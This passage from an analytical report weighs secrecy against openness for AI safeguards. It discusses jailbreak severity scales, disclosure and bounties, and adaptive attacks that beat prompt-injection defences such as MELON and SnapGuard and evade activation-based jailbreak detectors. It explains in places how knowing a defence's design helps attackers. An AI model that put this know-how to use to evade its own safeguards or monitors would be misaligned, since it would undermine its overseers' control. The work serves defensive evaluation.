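Pavlovic's second idea is that some attacks are easy to run but very hard to think of. Computational complexity counts the steps needed to run an attack. He proposes measuring "logical complexity" as well, which counts the steps needed to derive the attack from a description of the system. A system S would be logically secure if the distance

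**D(S, A)**

were large for every attack A on it, where D is roughly the time that the shortest program for turning S's code into A's code takes to run. He imagines a system that nobody could break without proving that P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture in computer science with a million-dollar prize. Most experts believe the conjecture, so an attack probably exists, but the best mathematicians have looked for a proof for years without success.

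This attractive idea doesn't support keeping a mechanism secret, because the distance starts from S's own code, which Pavlovic assumes the attacker has. He makes that assumption because he accepts that reverse engineering is usually easy. In this report's notation, a logically secure system has a low A(full, B) for any realistic amount of skill and time, so it is robust. Pavlovic gives no working example.

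Pavlovic's argument for hiding the defender's methods is weaker. It rests on a toy game in which two players with equal forces push at each other's borders. A defender who only repairs the wall loses, while one who gives up a little ground to study the attacker eventually wins. Pavlovic acknowledges that the game assumes the attacker always takes the bait. The defender also wins mainly by learning about the attacker, and the game provides no estimate of how much obscurity helps.

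### What a hidden choice is worth

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tried to measure how transparency affects security in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. They studied attacks in which the attacker alters an image to fool their own model, called a surrogate, then sends the image to the defender's model in the hope of fooling that too. The attacker needs no access to the defender's model while preparing the image and only one attempt, so rate limits don't help.

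They tested nine attacks across 181 image classifiers, 18 of which served as surrogates. Only some of the models had defences against altered images. The table gives the target's average error rate across the nine attacks when the surrogate was a defended model of middling robustness.

| Target model | Error rate, undefended surrogate | Error rate, defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 77.4% | 26.8% |
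| CIFAR-10, defended | 14.8% | 21.3% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 57.4% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet, defended | 30.0% | 32.6% |

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are standard collections of labelled images. The error rates include mistakes made without any attack, which range from 6% to 28%. In every row the attacker does better on average with a surrogate that matches the target. A likely reason is that ordinary models share many weaknesses that defensive training removes, so an attack built on an ordinary model relies on weaknesses that a defended target lacks. Two findings fit this explanation, though neither proves it. Fenaux and colleagues found that it hardly mattered how robust the defended surrogate was. Also, one attack, which retrains its surrogate in a way that may remove the defence, worked unusually well against undefended targets when built on defended surrogates.

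If matching helps, an attacker would like to know which kind of model the defender chose. Fenaux and colleagues compared a Nash game, in which both sides choose at the same time, with a Stackelberg game, in which the defender chooses first and the attacker sees the choice. An example with invented numbers shows how they differ. A company can run filter X or filter Y, and an attacker can prepare for one of them. The entries are attack success rates.

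| | Company runs X | Company runs Y |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker prepares for X | 50% | 10% |
| Attacker prepares for Y | 20% | 40% |

If the company has to announce which filter it uses, the attacker prepares for that filter and succeeds 50% of the time against X or 40% against Y, so the company picks Y. If it can keep the choice secret, it can toss a coin. An attacker who prepares for X then succeeds 50% of the time against X and 10% against Y, which averages 30%. One who prepares for Y succeeds 20% of the time against X and 40% against Y, which also averages 30%. Hiding the choice cuts the attacker's success rate from 40% to 30%.

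The real differences were much smaller. Fenaux and colleagues compared the games for each attack on each set of images, which gave 18 cases. Announcing the choice made the defender worse off in 11 of them, by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points, and made no difference in the other 7. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, announcing made no difference on CIFAR-10 and left the defender 0.18 points worse off on ImageNet. To get the benefit of secrecy on ImageNet, the defender would have to run an undefended model about 12% of the time, which would be hard for most companies to justify to their customers.

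The secret in these games is also closer to a key than to a mechanism. In the example, the company could publish the designs of both filters, the whole table and the fact that it tosses a fair coin, and the attacker would still succeed only 30% of the time. Only the result of the toss has to stay hidden. The Stackelberg defender does worse because the rules force it to commit to one option and reveal which. Kerckhoffs could have accepted a secret coin toss, provided the company could easily toss again and an attacker couldn't learn the result by querying. So the study supports hiding random choices, which had a small measured benefit on image classifiers, but it leaves open whether hiding the design itself would help.

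The same data suggest that evaluators who model real attackers can easily underestimate how resourceful they are. Earlier benchmarks had used only undefended surrogates. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the strongest attack using an undefended surrogate added 4.6 points to the error rate, while the strongest using a defended surrogate added 17.2. An attacker wouldn't need a leak to switch to a defended surrogate and would only have to guess that the target had a defence.

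### Secrecy in severity scores

The view has had some influence on how companies rate jailbreaks. In July 2026, after a suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. Mitchell (2026) explains in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that the scale should help companies and governments discuss the risks. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

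A rater scores a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and a jailbreak that scores zero here is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. Breadth is how many different tasks it works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, and discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. The sum of the four scores sets a minimum level, which raters can raise, for instance if no fix is likely soon, but can't lower.

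The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since released version 1.0 of a similar Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that it has four scores, each from 0 to 3, which are grouped into severity and likelihood and combined into a rating from low to critical. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

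| | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the score | Discoverability | Ease of discovery |
| Gets zero | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps the technique confidential | Very high spending on computation, elevated access or specialised infrastructure |
| Gets the top score | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | Anyone can look it up and use it |

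A zero on Anthropic's scale can mean that a jailbreak takes months of specialist work to find, and so stays hard for the next person to find, or that a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential, though it might have taken only ten minutes to find. The Forum's zero, as Tom's Hardware describes it, is based on resources, with no mention of confidentiality. On both scales, the secret that lowers the score is the attack, not the safeguard's design, so neither scale directly supports hiding how a safeguard works.

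An obvious objection is that such a score can rise while the model and its safeguards stay the same, which a measure of robustness shouldn't do. A confidential jailbreak that scores zero one day gets the maximum score the next if somebody publishes it.

The reply is that these ratings are for deciding what to fix first, not for measuring robustness. In *Explained*, Kumari says the Forum aims to help developers identify the vulnerabilities that need attention. A public jailbreak does need attention sooner than one known only to its finder. Severity is also supposed to change with circumstances. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would score CJS-0.

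This reply is convincing as long as people use the scores only to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. A company that cited a lack of high-severity jailbreaks as evidence of strong safeguards would be counting a reporter's silence as part of that strength. The confidentiality rule is risky even for ordering repairs, because a low score can delay a fix and give somebody else more time to find a jailbreak that at least one person has already found.

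The rule also depends on researchers being willing to report what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. Anthropic has opened a programme for reports about Fable 5. A developer could reduce the remaining risk by giving each confidential jailbreak a second score for how severe it would be if it became public the next day.

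## The view that safeguards should be open to public scrutiny

People who favour public scrutiny want outsiders to be able to study a safeguard, because they expect outsiders to find flaws that the company and its testers miss. This goes further than Kerckhoffs's rule or testing with full knowledge, neither of which requires a company to publish anything.

Publishing a design immediately weakens the safeguard by the size of the knowledge gap, which is small for a filter like Granite and large for one like Curtain. Any benefit comes later, when outsiders report flaws and the company fixes them. A company that hasn't measured the gap doesn't know how much publishing would weaken its safeguard, and the benefit depends on who examines the safeguard and whether the fixes work.

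### The argument from computer security

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, ask what AI developers can learn from security researchers, who have argued with companies about openness for decades. They concede that hiding how a system works can help protect it. If a company builds the best defences it can and keeps the design secret, attackers have to work out the design before they can look for flaws. They object to relying on obscurity as the main protection, which they think gives a false sense of security. They also think experience shows that secrecy tends to weaken designs indirectly. For instance, customers can't see how secure a secret design is, so its maker has little incentive to improve it.

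Much of the case for public scrutiny is the "many eyes" argument that flaws are easier to find when more people look for them. The US standards agency NIST chooses new cryptographic methods through public competitions. Entrants must publish a full description of their method, and anyone may try to break it. Companies then use the winning methods even in products whose wider design is secret. Hall and colleagues also cite Bruce Schneier's warning that open code becomes safer only if people study it and developers fix bugs promptly.

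The longest example given for this view is anonymisation, the removal of identifying details from data about people. Organisations including AOL and Netflix published supposedly anonymous records, and researchers then identified some of the people in them. Critics had voiced doubts before, but organisations became more careful because of the working attacks. Researchers also developed differential privacy, a mathematical way to reason about how much a published result reveals about any one person. This is good evidence that publishing attacks can end a bad practice, but it is weaker support for publishing first and learning from the consequences, because nobody could take the records back.

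Hall and colleagues also want developers to publish threat models that include what a system does *not* protect against. Ideally, anyone who thought of a new threat could read a short document and see whether the system was supposed to stop it.

They see several differences between AI and the systems that security researchers are used to:

- **Training data.** Ordinary software usually keeps its design separate from the private data it handles. A model's behaviour depends on its training data, so outsiders can't fully analyse the model without it, but publishing the data could expose people's private information.
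- **Reporting flaws.** It is often unclear whom a researcher should tell. If a model has memorised somebody's records, the candidates include the developer, the owner of the data and the people described in it.
- **Trade-offs.** Making a model better at protecting private data can make it worse at its job, and a change to one property can have accidental effects on others.
- **Metrics.** Developers train models and guardrails to do well on some measure that stands in for what they really want. People who know the measure can game it.

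Hall and colleagues say that security has no good parallel for a system that becomes less useful when its full details are public. Of the differences, this one matters most for safeguards. A classifier's score is only an estimate of how harmful a request is, and an attacker who knows how the score is calculated can look for harmful requests that score low. The experience of other security researchers therefore offers the least guidance here, though Hall and colleagues still expect openness about metrics to bring important benefits.

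The historical evidence is also weaker than security researchers' confidence might suggest. Hall and colleagues describe much of it as folklore, with few written records. Better evidence would be hard to get, because nobody can observe how an open system would have fared if its makers had kept it closed.

### A game about who finds the flaw

Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, tried to fill this gap with theory. (Sunoo Park co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent.) Unlike the transfer-attack game, which had one attacker and one defender, Park and Park's model has many hackers who each decide which system is worth examining.

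Good hackers report a flaw so somebody can fix it, while bad hackers exploit or sell it. Each hacker picks one system to examine, or none. Examining an open system is free, and examining a closed one costs *k*. Bad hackers gain more from a flaw, since a ransom or sale can bring in far more than the reputation and modest reward a researcher gets. A system counts as more secure if a good hacker is more likely, and a bad hacker less likely, to find its flaw first.

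If *n* hackers examine the same system, hacker *i* finds the flaw first with probability

**w(s_i) / [w(s_1) + w(s_2) + … + w(s_n)]**

where s_i is the hacker's skill and *w* is a function that gives more skilled hackers more weight. Two hackers with weights 3 and 1 would have chances of 75% and 25%. A hacker who is the only one to examine a system always finds its flaw.

An example with invented numbers shows how this sorts the hackers. There are two equally skilled hackers and two systems, one open and one closed. Each hacker has a 20% chance of being bad, and neither knows whether the other is good or bad. A flaw is worth 4 to a good hacker and 10 to a bad one, and examining the closed system reduces a hacker's payoff by 2.

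Suppose good hackers choose the open system and bad hackers choose the closed one. A hacker who examines the open system then has an 80% chance of meeting the other hacker there, and so a 60% chance of finding the flaw first (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5). In the closed system, the chance of finding it first is 90% by the same calculation. The table shows each hacker's expected gain.

| | Open system | Closed system |
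|---|---|---|
| Good hacker | 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 | 4 × 0.9 − 2 = 1.6 |
| Bad hacker | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 10 × 0.9 − 2 = 7 |

Neither type of hacker would gain by switching systems, so this is an equilibrium. A good hacker finds the open system's flaw first 96% of the time, and a bad hacker never does. In the closed system, a bad hacker finds the flaw first 36% of the time, and otherwise nobody looks. The closed system is less crowded, but only bad hackers value a flaw enough to make getting in worthwhile. When skill varies, as it does in Park and Park's model, good and bad hackers separate less completely between the two systems.

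The result depends on the cost of examining the closed system. If that cost were 6, a bad hacker would gain at most 4 there, compared with 5 from sharing the open system with a rival. Nobody would examine the closed system, so secrecy would work perfectly. Park and Park rule this out in their simplest model by assuming that a flaw is worth at least twice the cost of examination to a bad hacker.

Park and Park's main theorem covers any finite number of systems with different values and costs, and a random number of hackers. Each hacker's reward is the system's value multiplied by a personal motivation, which tends to be higher for bad hackers. They prove that if β is the share of hackers who are bad, then in any equilibrium where somebody examines a closed system, bad hackers win more than β of the total value won from closed systems and less than β of the value won from open ones.

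Park and Park also prove a stronger result: when λ is large, any open system is more likely than any closed one to have its flaw found first by a good hacker, and less likely to have it found first by a bad one. This result also requires that bad hackers clearly outnumber good ones, relative to their shares of the population, at the very highest levels of motivation. Throughout, they assume that good and bad hackers are equally skilled.

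The required size of λ depends on how much good and bad hackers differ. With one system of each kind and a fifth of hackers bad, Park and Park calculate that 6 to 28 hackers are enough if good hackers are on average half as motivated as bad ones, and 15 to 4,303 if they are 95% as motivated. These are cautious upper bounds, so fewer hackers would probably be enough.

Park and Park note that their proof requires at least a few good hackers who can examine the open system without effort or risk. If examining it takes every hacker even a little effort or risk, then as the number of hackers grows, only the most motivated examine anything, and the mix of good and bad hackers becomes the same in every system. Park and Park expect open systems to remain safer at realistic numbers of hackers, but they haven't proved it. The caveat matters for AI because testing a safeguard usually requires an account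 and some time, and the tester risks a ban. However, Park and Park treat accidental discoveries as involving no effort or risk, and when a model has millions of users, some of them must make such discoveries.

### What the game leaves out

In the game, secrecy can discourage a hacker from looking for a flaw but can't make the search fail. Yet Hall and colleagues conceded that a hidden design can make flaws harder to find. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, government bodies, private organisations and internal teams spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. In the game, a hacker searching alone would have been certain to find one. The theorem therefore helps explain who finds a flaw that somebody is going to find, but not how many flaws stay hidden because the design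 is secret.

Park and Park also use "open" for anything that makes examination easier, such as promising not to sue researchers or paying for reports. A company could do both without publishing anything about its classifiers.

It could also lower the cost of examination for good hackers alone. Suppose the closed system in the example no longer has a cost for researchers the company has vetted, but still has a cost of 2 for bad hackers. Good hackers then spread out until both systems are equally crowded. Bad hackers no longer have a reason to take on the cost of the closed system, so only good hackers examine it. Changing this one assumption makes the closed system the safer of the two, because a good hacker finds its flaw first 75% of the time and a bad hacker never does.

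A company can't always tell the two types of hacker apart. Park and Park quote an anonymous hacker who reports flaws today but would have taken "every dollar" 10 or 15 years ago, when money was tighter. Still, I think the game is a better argument for helping researchers than for publishing designs.

### When a report leads to a fix

Park and Park's game ends when somebody finds the flaw. They count a win by a good hacker as a success because good hackers report flaws and seek to have them fixed, but they don't model what happens next, and a reported jailbreak may well go unfixed.

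The Amazon report on Fable 5 led to a patch less than three weeks after the US government restricted the model. But the patch, a new classifier from Anthropic, also flags more innocent requests during routine coding and debugging. A conventional software patch can usually remove a bug without blocking legitimate work, but each patch to a classifier may further reduce what the product can do by a little.

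A developer can make this kind of fix if the jailbreak leaves a recognisable pattern and the developer can gather examples of it. This is one reason Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5. Some jailbreaks are much harder to patch, such as one that, in Anthropic's words, "exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch".

Publicizing a weakness does not always get it fixed. When a researcher posted what he called a Fable 5 jailbreak, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that he had only coaxed the model into continuing after it had refused. The company called this a well-known and longstanding limitation of nearly all large language models, and said that separate classifiers still protected against the most dangerous uses. Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing the finding down. But if its description is right, years of public knowledge have not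 led any developer to remove the weakness from refusal training. Anthropic has responded by adding other layers of protection around it.

A weakness shared by many models also makes it harder to decide when to publish. Security researchers usually tell the developer privately and delay publication so that the developer can fix the problem first. If ten companies' models have the same weakness, the researcher has to tell all ten and wait for the slowest to fix it. If the researcher publishes when only one company has a fix, that company's users are protected, but attackers can use the method on the other nine companies' models.

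No delay in publishing a flaw is long enough to protect copies of an open-weight model that have already been downloaded, because attackers can keep running the old version after the developer releases a safer one. Publishing the flaw might improve future models. Keeping it secret does little to protect the existing copies, because attackers with the weights can search for weaknesses on their own machines or retrain the model until it stops refusing.

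Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion by Sam Marks, who draws on work by Jeff Kaufman, that AI is more like biosecurity than computer security because its vulnerabilities are similarly hard to fix. People who study dangerous pathogens can't count on fixing a vulnerability quickly, so they have more reason to be careful about what they publish.

The two-hacker example shows roughly how much fixes matter. Suppose good hackers eventually publish whatever they find, and the company fixes a share *f* of the flaws beforehand. Attackers then get a working method against the open system in 96% × (1 − *f*) of cases, compared with 36% for the closed system. The open system is safer only if the company fixes more than 62.5% of the flaws. The exact threshold means little because the numbers are invented, but a threshold exists whenever openness leads to more discoveries.

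Park and Park note that AI tools now find software flaws faster than developers can repair them. They argue that if this makes reporting less rewarding, good hackers will be even less willing to pay to examine closed systems, which would only strengthen their results. This holds for their result about who finds a flaw first. But the point of having a good hacker find it first is that somebody then fixes it, and a backlog of repairs makes that less likely.

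### Partial openness in practice

AI companies can publish some things about a safeguard and not others. For example, Anthropic has published what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should block, dividing requests into four categories, but not how the classifiers recognise what to block.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
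| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, analysing logs | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

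Anthropic also lists activities that these classifiers don't cover, including fraud without malware, cheating in games and solving captchas. Other classifiers block some of these, and Anthropic doesn't consider others harmful. It says it isn't trying to stop people from extracting the system prompt.

The list makes outside criticism easier. A user can show that the classifier has made a mistake by Anthropic's own standard if Fable 5 refuses to debug a program, and a researcher can show that the safeguard has failed if it writes ransomware. The list also shows attackers which kinds of request Anthropic tolerates, and so what a disguised request should resemble. This is a reasonable trade. The list gives outsiders part of the threat model that Hall and colleagues ask for, but it does not specify how skilled or well funded an attacker the classifiers should withstand.

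In the same post, Anthropic endorses the long-held view that responsible public disclosure of software vulnerabilities helps defenders more than attackers. However, its draft severity scale rewards confidentiality. These positions are compatible if jailbreaks are harder to fix than software bugs, though Anthropic doesn't make that argument.

Anthropic has promised the US government early access to certain new models and their safeguards. It also says it will share the safeguards it builds in response to significant jailbreaks so that officials can test them independently. For everyone else, it has opened a programme for reporting potential cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform that handles reports of flaws for many companies. The announcements don't mention a reward. Anthropic is also setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

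Anthropic's separate *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* covers universal jailbreaks that get past Constitutional Classifiers, the filters around the company's more capable models. Its aims include providing a single legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public and testing whether Anthropic's monitoring detects the attacks. An earlier version offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in high-risk areas such as chemical and biological weapons, and gave participants early access to unreleased safeguards. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced another round on unreleased classifiers.

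A bounty can draw good hackers towards a closed system. In the two-hacker example, a flaw is worth 4 to the good hacker, who would prefer the closed system if a bounty raised that value above about 6.7. However, a bounty restricted to universal jailbreaks pays nothing for a narrow one like the one Amazon found, even though it was serious enough for the government to restrict the model.

Researchers also need to know that a company won't punish them for looking for vulnerabilities. Hall and colleagues report that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work this requires, and that even some bug bounties have such restrictions. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against good-faith research. HackerOne's record of Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure programme lists a "gold standard" safe harbour but leaves the AI safe harbour field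 empty. The programme no longer takes submissions, and the empty field doesn't show that Anthropic would sue anybody over a jailbreak, but a researcher would want an explicit promise before spending weeks on one.

Anthropic's bounty program for conventional security flaws requires participants to create accounts with their HackerOne email addresses, which helps the company investigate and confirm their reports. A similar rule for jailbreak research could help monitors tell researchers from attackers. A researcher who probes a classifier from an ordinary account without telling the company looks much like an attacker and may well be banned.

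## How much attackers gain from knowing the mechanism

The dispute over secrecy would matter much less if attackers gained little from knowing how a safeguard works. Researchers have often shown that defences that score very well in tests fail once attackers adapt to them. They have rarely measured how much of the failure comes from attackers knowing the mechanism, because attackers who study a defence usually also get more attempts and more feedback.

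### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although the developers of most had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

| Family | Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attack |
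|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | 95% or more |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 95% or more |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to block harmful requests | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | Every case tested |
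| Training | MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate classifier flags suspicious text | 90% or more |
| Filtering | PIGuard | A separate classifier flags suspicious text | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Checks whether a hidden test instruction still works next to the untrusted text | Every case tested |
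| Secret knowledge | MELON | Repeats the task with a hidden dummy request and compares the model's actions | 95% |

Three of the attack methods were automated. Gradient attacks calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to help. Reinforcement learning trains a second language model to write attacks, rewarding it for progress. Search attacks use a language model to repeatedly rewrite the most promising attempts. The researchers also held a contest in which more than 500 people attacked AI agents for $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, they chose the methods they expected to work best. They warn that the rates aren't comparable between defences because the benchmarks differ.

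Many of the tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office-style tasks while an attacker plants text in the material it reads. Nasr and colleagues found that AgentDojo's static attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, while their search attack succeeded at least 95% of the time. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on the same benchmark, and the search attack reached 96%. PIGuard was the most effective filter, but the search attack still succeeded 71% of the time against it. An agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it.

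The lowest and highest figures in these pairs don't apply to every model. The 1% comes from running Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist prompt injection. The static attack beat Spotlighting 28% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the search attack beat it only 47% of the time with OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini.

### Why these pairs don't measure the knowledge gap

The 94-point difference between MetaSecAlign's 2% on the static test and 96% on the adaptive one may reflect changes in the attacker's knowledge, feedback and budget. It therefore can't be taken as the knowledge gap, which holds the attacker's budget fixed.

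The static attack is a fixed template written without any particular defence in mind. The reinforcement-learning attacker received the methods section of each defence's paper. The search attacker saw the model's response to each attempt and a score from 1 to 10, and against filters it also saw the filter's confidence that the text was malicious. It could make up to 800 queries per scenario. Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed generous computation because they wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how much work it took.

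The table gives their attack success rates on AgentDojo for models with no added defence. It shows how much these rates can change even when attackers learn nothing new about a defence.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
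| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Attack success rises by 70 points on Gemini and 75 on GPT-5 Mini in the top row, where there is no added defence for the attacker to know about. Feedback, repeated attempts and better attack-writing account for all of that rise. The GPT-5 Mini columns also show that a static score can be poor evidence that a defence works. A developer who added Spotlighting to GPT-5 Mini could truthfully report that the static attack never worked, but it never worked without Spotlighting either.

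Practice also mattered when the attacker's knowledge stayed the same. The reinforcement-learning attacker had a description of Data Sentinel from the start, but its first, simple attempts failed immediately. Partway through training it found a few attempts that partly worked, and it then improved very quickly. The description alone wasn't enough for this attacker. There was no matching run without the description, so it is unknown whether the attacker would have succeeded without it.

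The same three variables change together in a newer benchmark for web agents, which are AI systems that click and type on websites for a user. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) showed agents innocent-looking pop-ups that led to an attacker's page or file. An attack succeeded if the agent entered login details, granted a permission or downloaded the file before the defence raised an alarm. Some agents received only a screenshot, while others also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. They tested each defence in 540 runs with each kind of agent.

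The non-adaptive attacker knew the website and the user's task but nothing about the defence, and used a fixed pop-up. The adaptive attacker was a language model with a written description of the defence, including its prompts and decision rules, but no weights. It also got feedback from the defence and had up to ten attempts at each page.

| Defence | What the agent saw | Non-adaptive | Adaptive | Rise in points |
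|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | Screenshot and list | 15.9% | 80.6% | 64.7 |
| SnapGuard | Screenshot only | 24.3% | 78.3% | 54.0 |
| ICD | Screenshot only | 36.9% | 69.8% | 32.9 |
| DeAction | Screenshot only | 60.9% | 88.3% | 27.4 |
| DeAction | Screenshot and list | 70.4% | 74.1% | 3.7 |
| Average of 11 defences | Screenshot and list | 81.4% | 92.0% | 10.6 |
| Average of 10 defences | Screenshot only | 78.2% | 91.9% | 13.7 |

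The average rise is small because most of the defences barely worked against the fixed pop-up, which succeeded about 90% of the time with no defence. SnapGuard is the exception, and its figures are similar to those of the invented filter Curtain. But nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms came from one check on the screenshot's visual complexity, and the attacker's feedback included the values SnapGuard had measured. An attacker who got those values without a description of SnapGuard might have done just as well. The published rates are therefore consistent with a knowledge gap for SnapGuard anywhere from close to zero to 65 points.

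Part of the rise did not come from evading a defence. Three simple detectors in the benchmark never raised an alarm on the original pop-ups, so the attacker had nothing to evade. The adaptive attack still did 4 to 7 points better against agents that used them, presumably because several attempts let the attacker find a more persuasive pop-up.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained one detector, WARD-2B, on their attack pages. Attack success rates fell from 87.0% and 91.5% on the two kinds of agent to zero, but the share of harmless pop-ups that set off a false alarm rose from 1.1% to 76.7% and 38.9%. The zero comes from tests on the original fixed pop-ups, and an attacker who adapted to the retrained detector could well do better.

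### MELON with and without its paper

The clearest comparison in *The Attacker Moves Second* concerns MELON, which protects agents that use tools such as email and calendars. MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON attributes the action to text planted in the tools' output and raises an alarm. The design relies on attackers not knowing about the replacement request.

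Nasr and colleagues tried their search attack on MELON, using Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model. Without explicit knowledge of the defence, the attack succeeded in 76% of scenarios. They then simulated an attacker with perfect knowledge of MELON's paper and code. This attacker quickly found a strategy suited to MELON's design and succeeded in 95% of scenarios.

**Measured knowledge gap = 95% − 76% = 19 percentage points**

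The static attack succeeded 23% of the time against the same defence and model. The success rate therefore rose 72 points from the static attack to the informed one, but 53 of those points came before the attacker knew anything about MELON. Attributing all 72 points to knowledge of the mechanism, rather than the remaining 19, would overestimate its effect almost fourfold.

Secrecy helped MELON a little, but the defence was weak even with it. If a company had kept the design completely private, this attack would still have succeeded in about three out of four scenarios. In this respect, MELON is more like Paper than Curtain.

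The 19-point difference is large relative to the protection MELON gave. With no defence, the search attack succeeded in every scenario on this model, so MELON can be credited with stopping it in 24% of scenarios while its design was secret and in only 5% once the attacker knew it. About four fifths of its protection therefore depended on secrecy, which gives anyone who has already deployed MELON a good reason not to publish the details. Someone still deciding whether to deploy it should care most that it failed in 76% of scenarios even when its design was secret.

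Knowing the mechanism may also reduce the number of attempts an attacker needs. With MELON in place, the informed attack on Llama first succeeded after a median of 13 queries, compared with 14 with no defence, excluding scenarios where it never succeeded. So when the attack did succeed on this model, MELON had added almost no work for an informed attacker. On the other three models, the median rose with MELON from 13 to 20, 37 to 77 and 58 to 110. Those results presumably come from informed attackers too, but there are no uninformed runs on those models for comparison.

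The estimate of 19 points is rough. It comes from 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with about 61 successes in one run and 76 in the other. If the two runs were independent samples, a 95% confidence interval would be about 8 to 30 points. Nasr and colleagues say that their search attack's results vary a lot from run to run and would probably improve with several fresh starts. They don't say whether the informed and uninformed attackers had the same number of queries. If the uninformed attacker had fewer, or failed in scenarios that a second run would have solved, the true gap is smaller.

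Another problem with calling all 19 points a knowledge gap is that the informed attacker knew MELON's replacement request as well as its general design. The request is a short piece of text that a company could change in minutes, so it is a candidate for a key, and the knowledge gap excludes keys. A fairer test would give the attacker the paper and code but let the defender write a new replacement request. If the informed attacker still reached 95%, the design would be at fault. If success fell to 76%, the replacement request would be acting as a key, and MELON's developers could publish everything else.

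The measured gain from knowing the mechanism can be negative, although the true gain can't be. In Eykholt and colleagues' test of a query detector, the attack with full access to the model evaded detection less often than the black-box attack, probably because its method was less suited to the situation.

### Detectors whose attackers had everything

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that look for signs of a jailbreak in a model's internal activity while it reads a prompt. The informed attacker had much more than a description of the detector, including the detector itself, the model's weights and the ability to compute gradients through both.

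Both attacks used the same gradient method and had access to the model. The ordinary attack tried only to make the model comply, while the informed attack also tried to make the prompt look harmless to the detector. The table shows how often each detector caught the attack on Llama 2 7B when set to flag about 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. MTK is the researchers' own design.

| Detector | Ordinary attack caught | Informed attack caught | Fall in points |
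|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 79 |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 73 |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 59 |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 10 |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 19 |

On a second model, Vicuna 7B, the first four detectors caught none of the informed attacks. These effects are much larger than MELON's 19 points, and the comparison is in some ways better controlled than those between static and adaptive attacks, because both attackers could see inside the model and used the same basic method. The informed attacker got feedback from the detector, but full knowledge includes that, since anyone with a detector's weights can run a private copy. The informed attacker also had some extra budget, because Zhang and colleagues tried several ways of balancing the two goals and kept the one that jailbroke the model most often.

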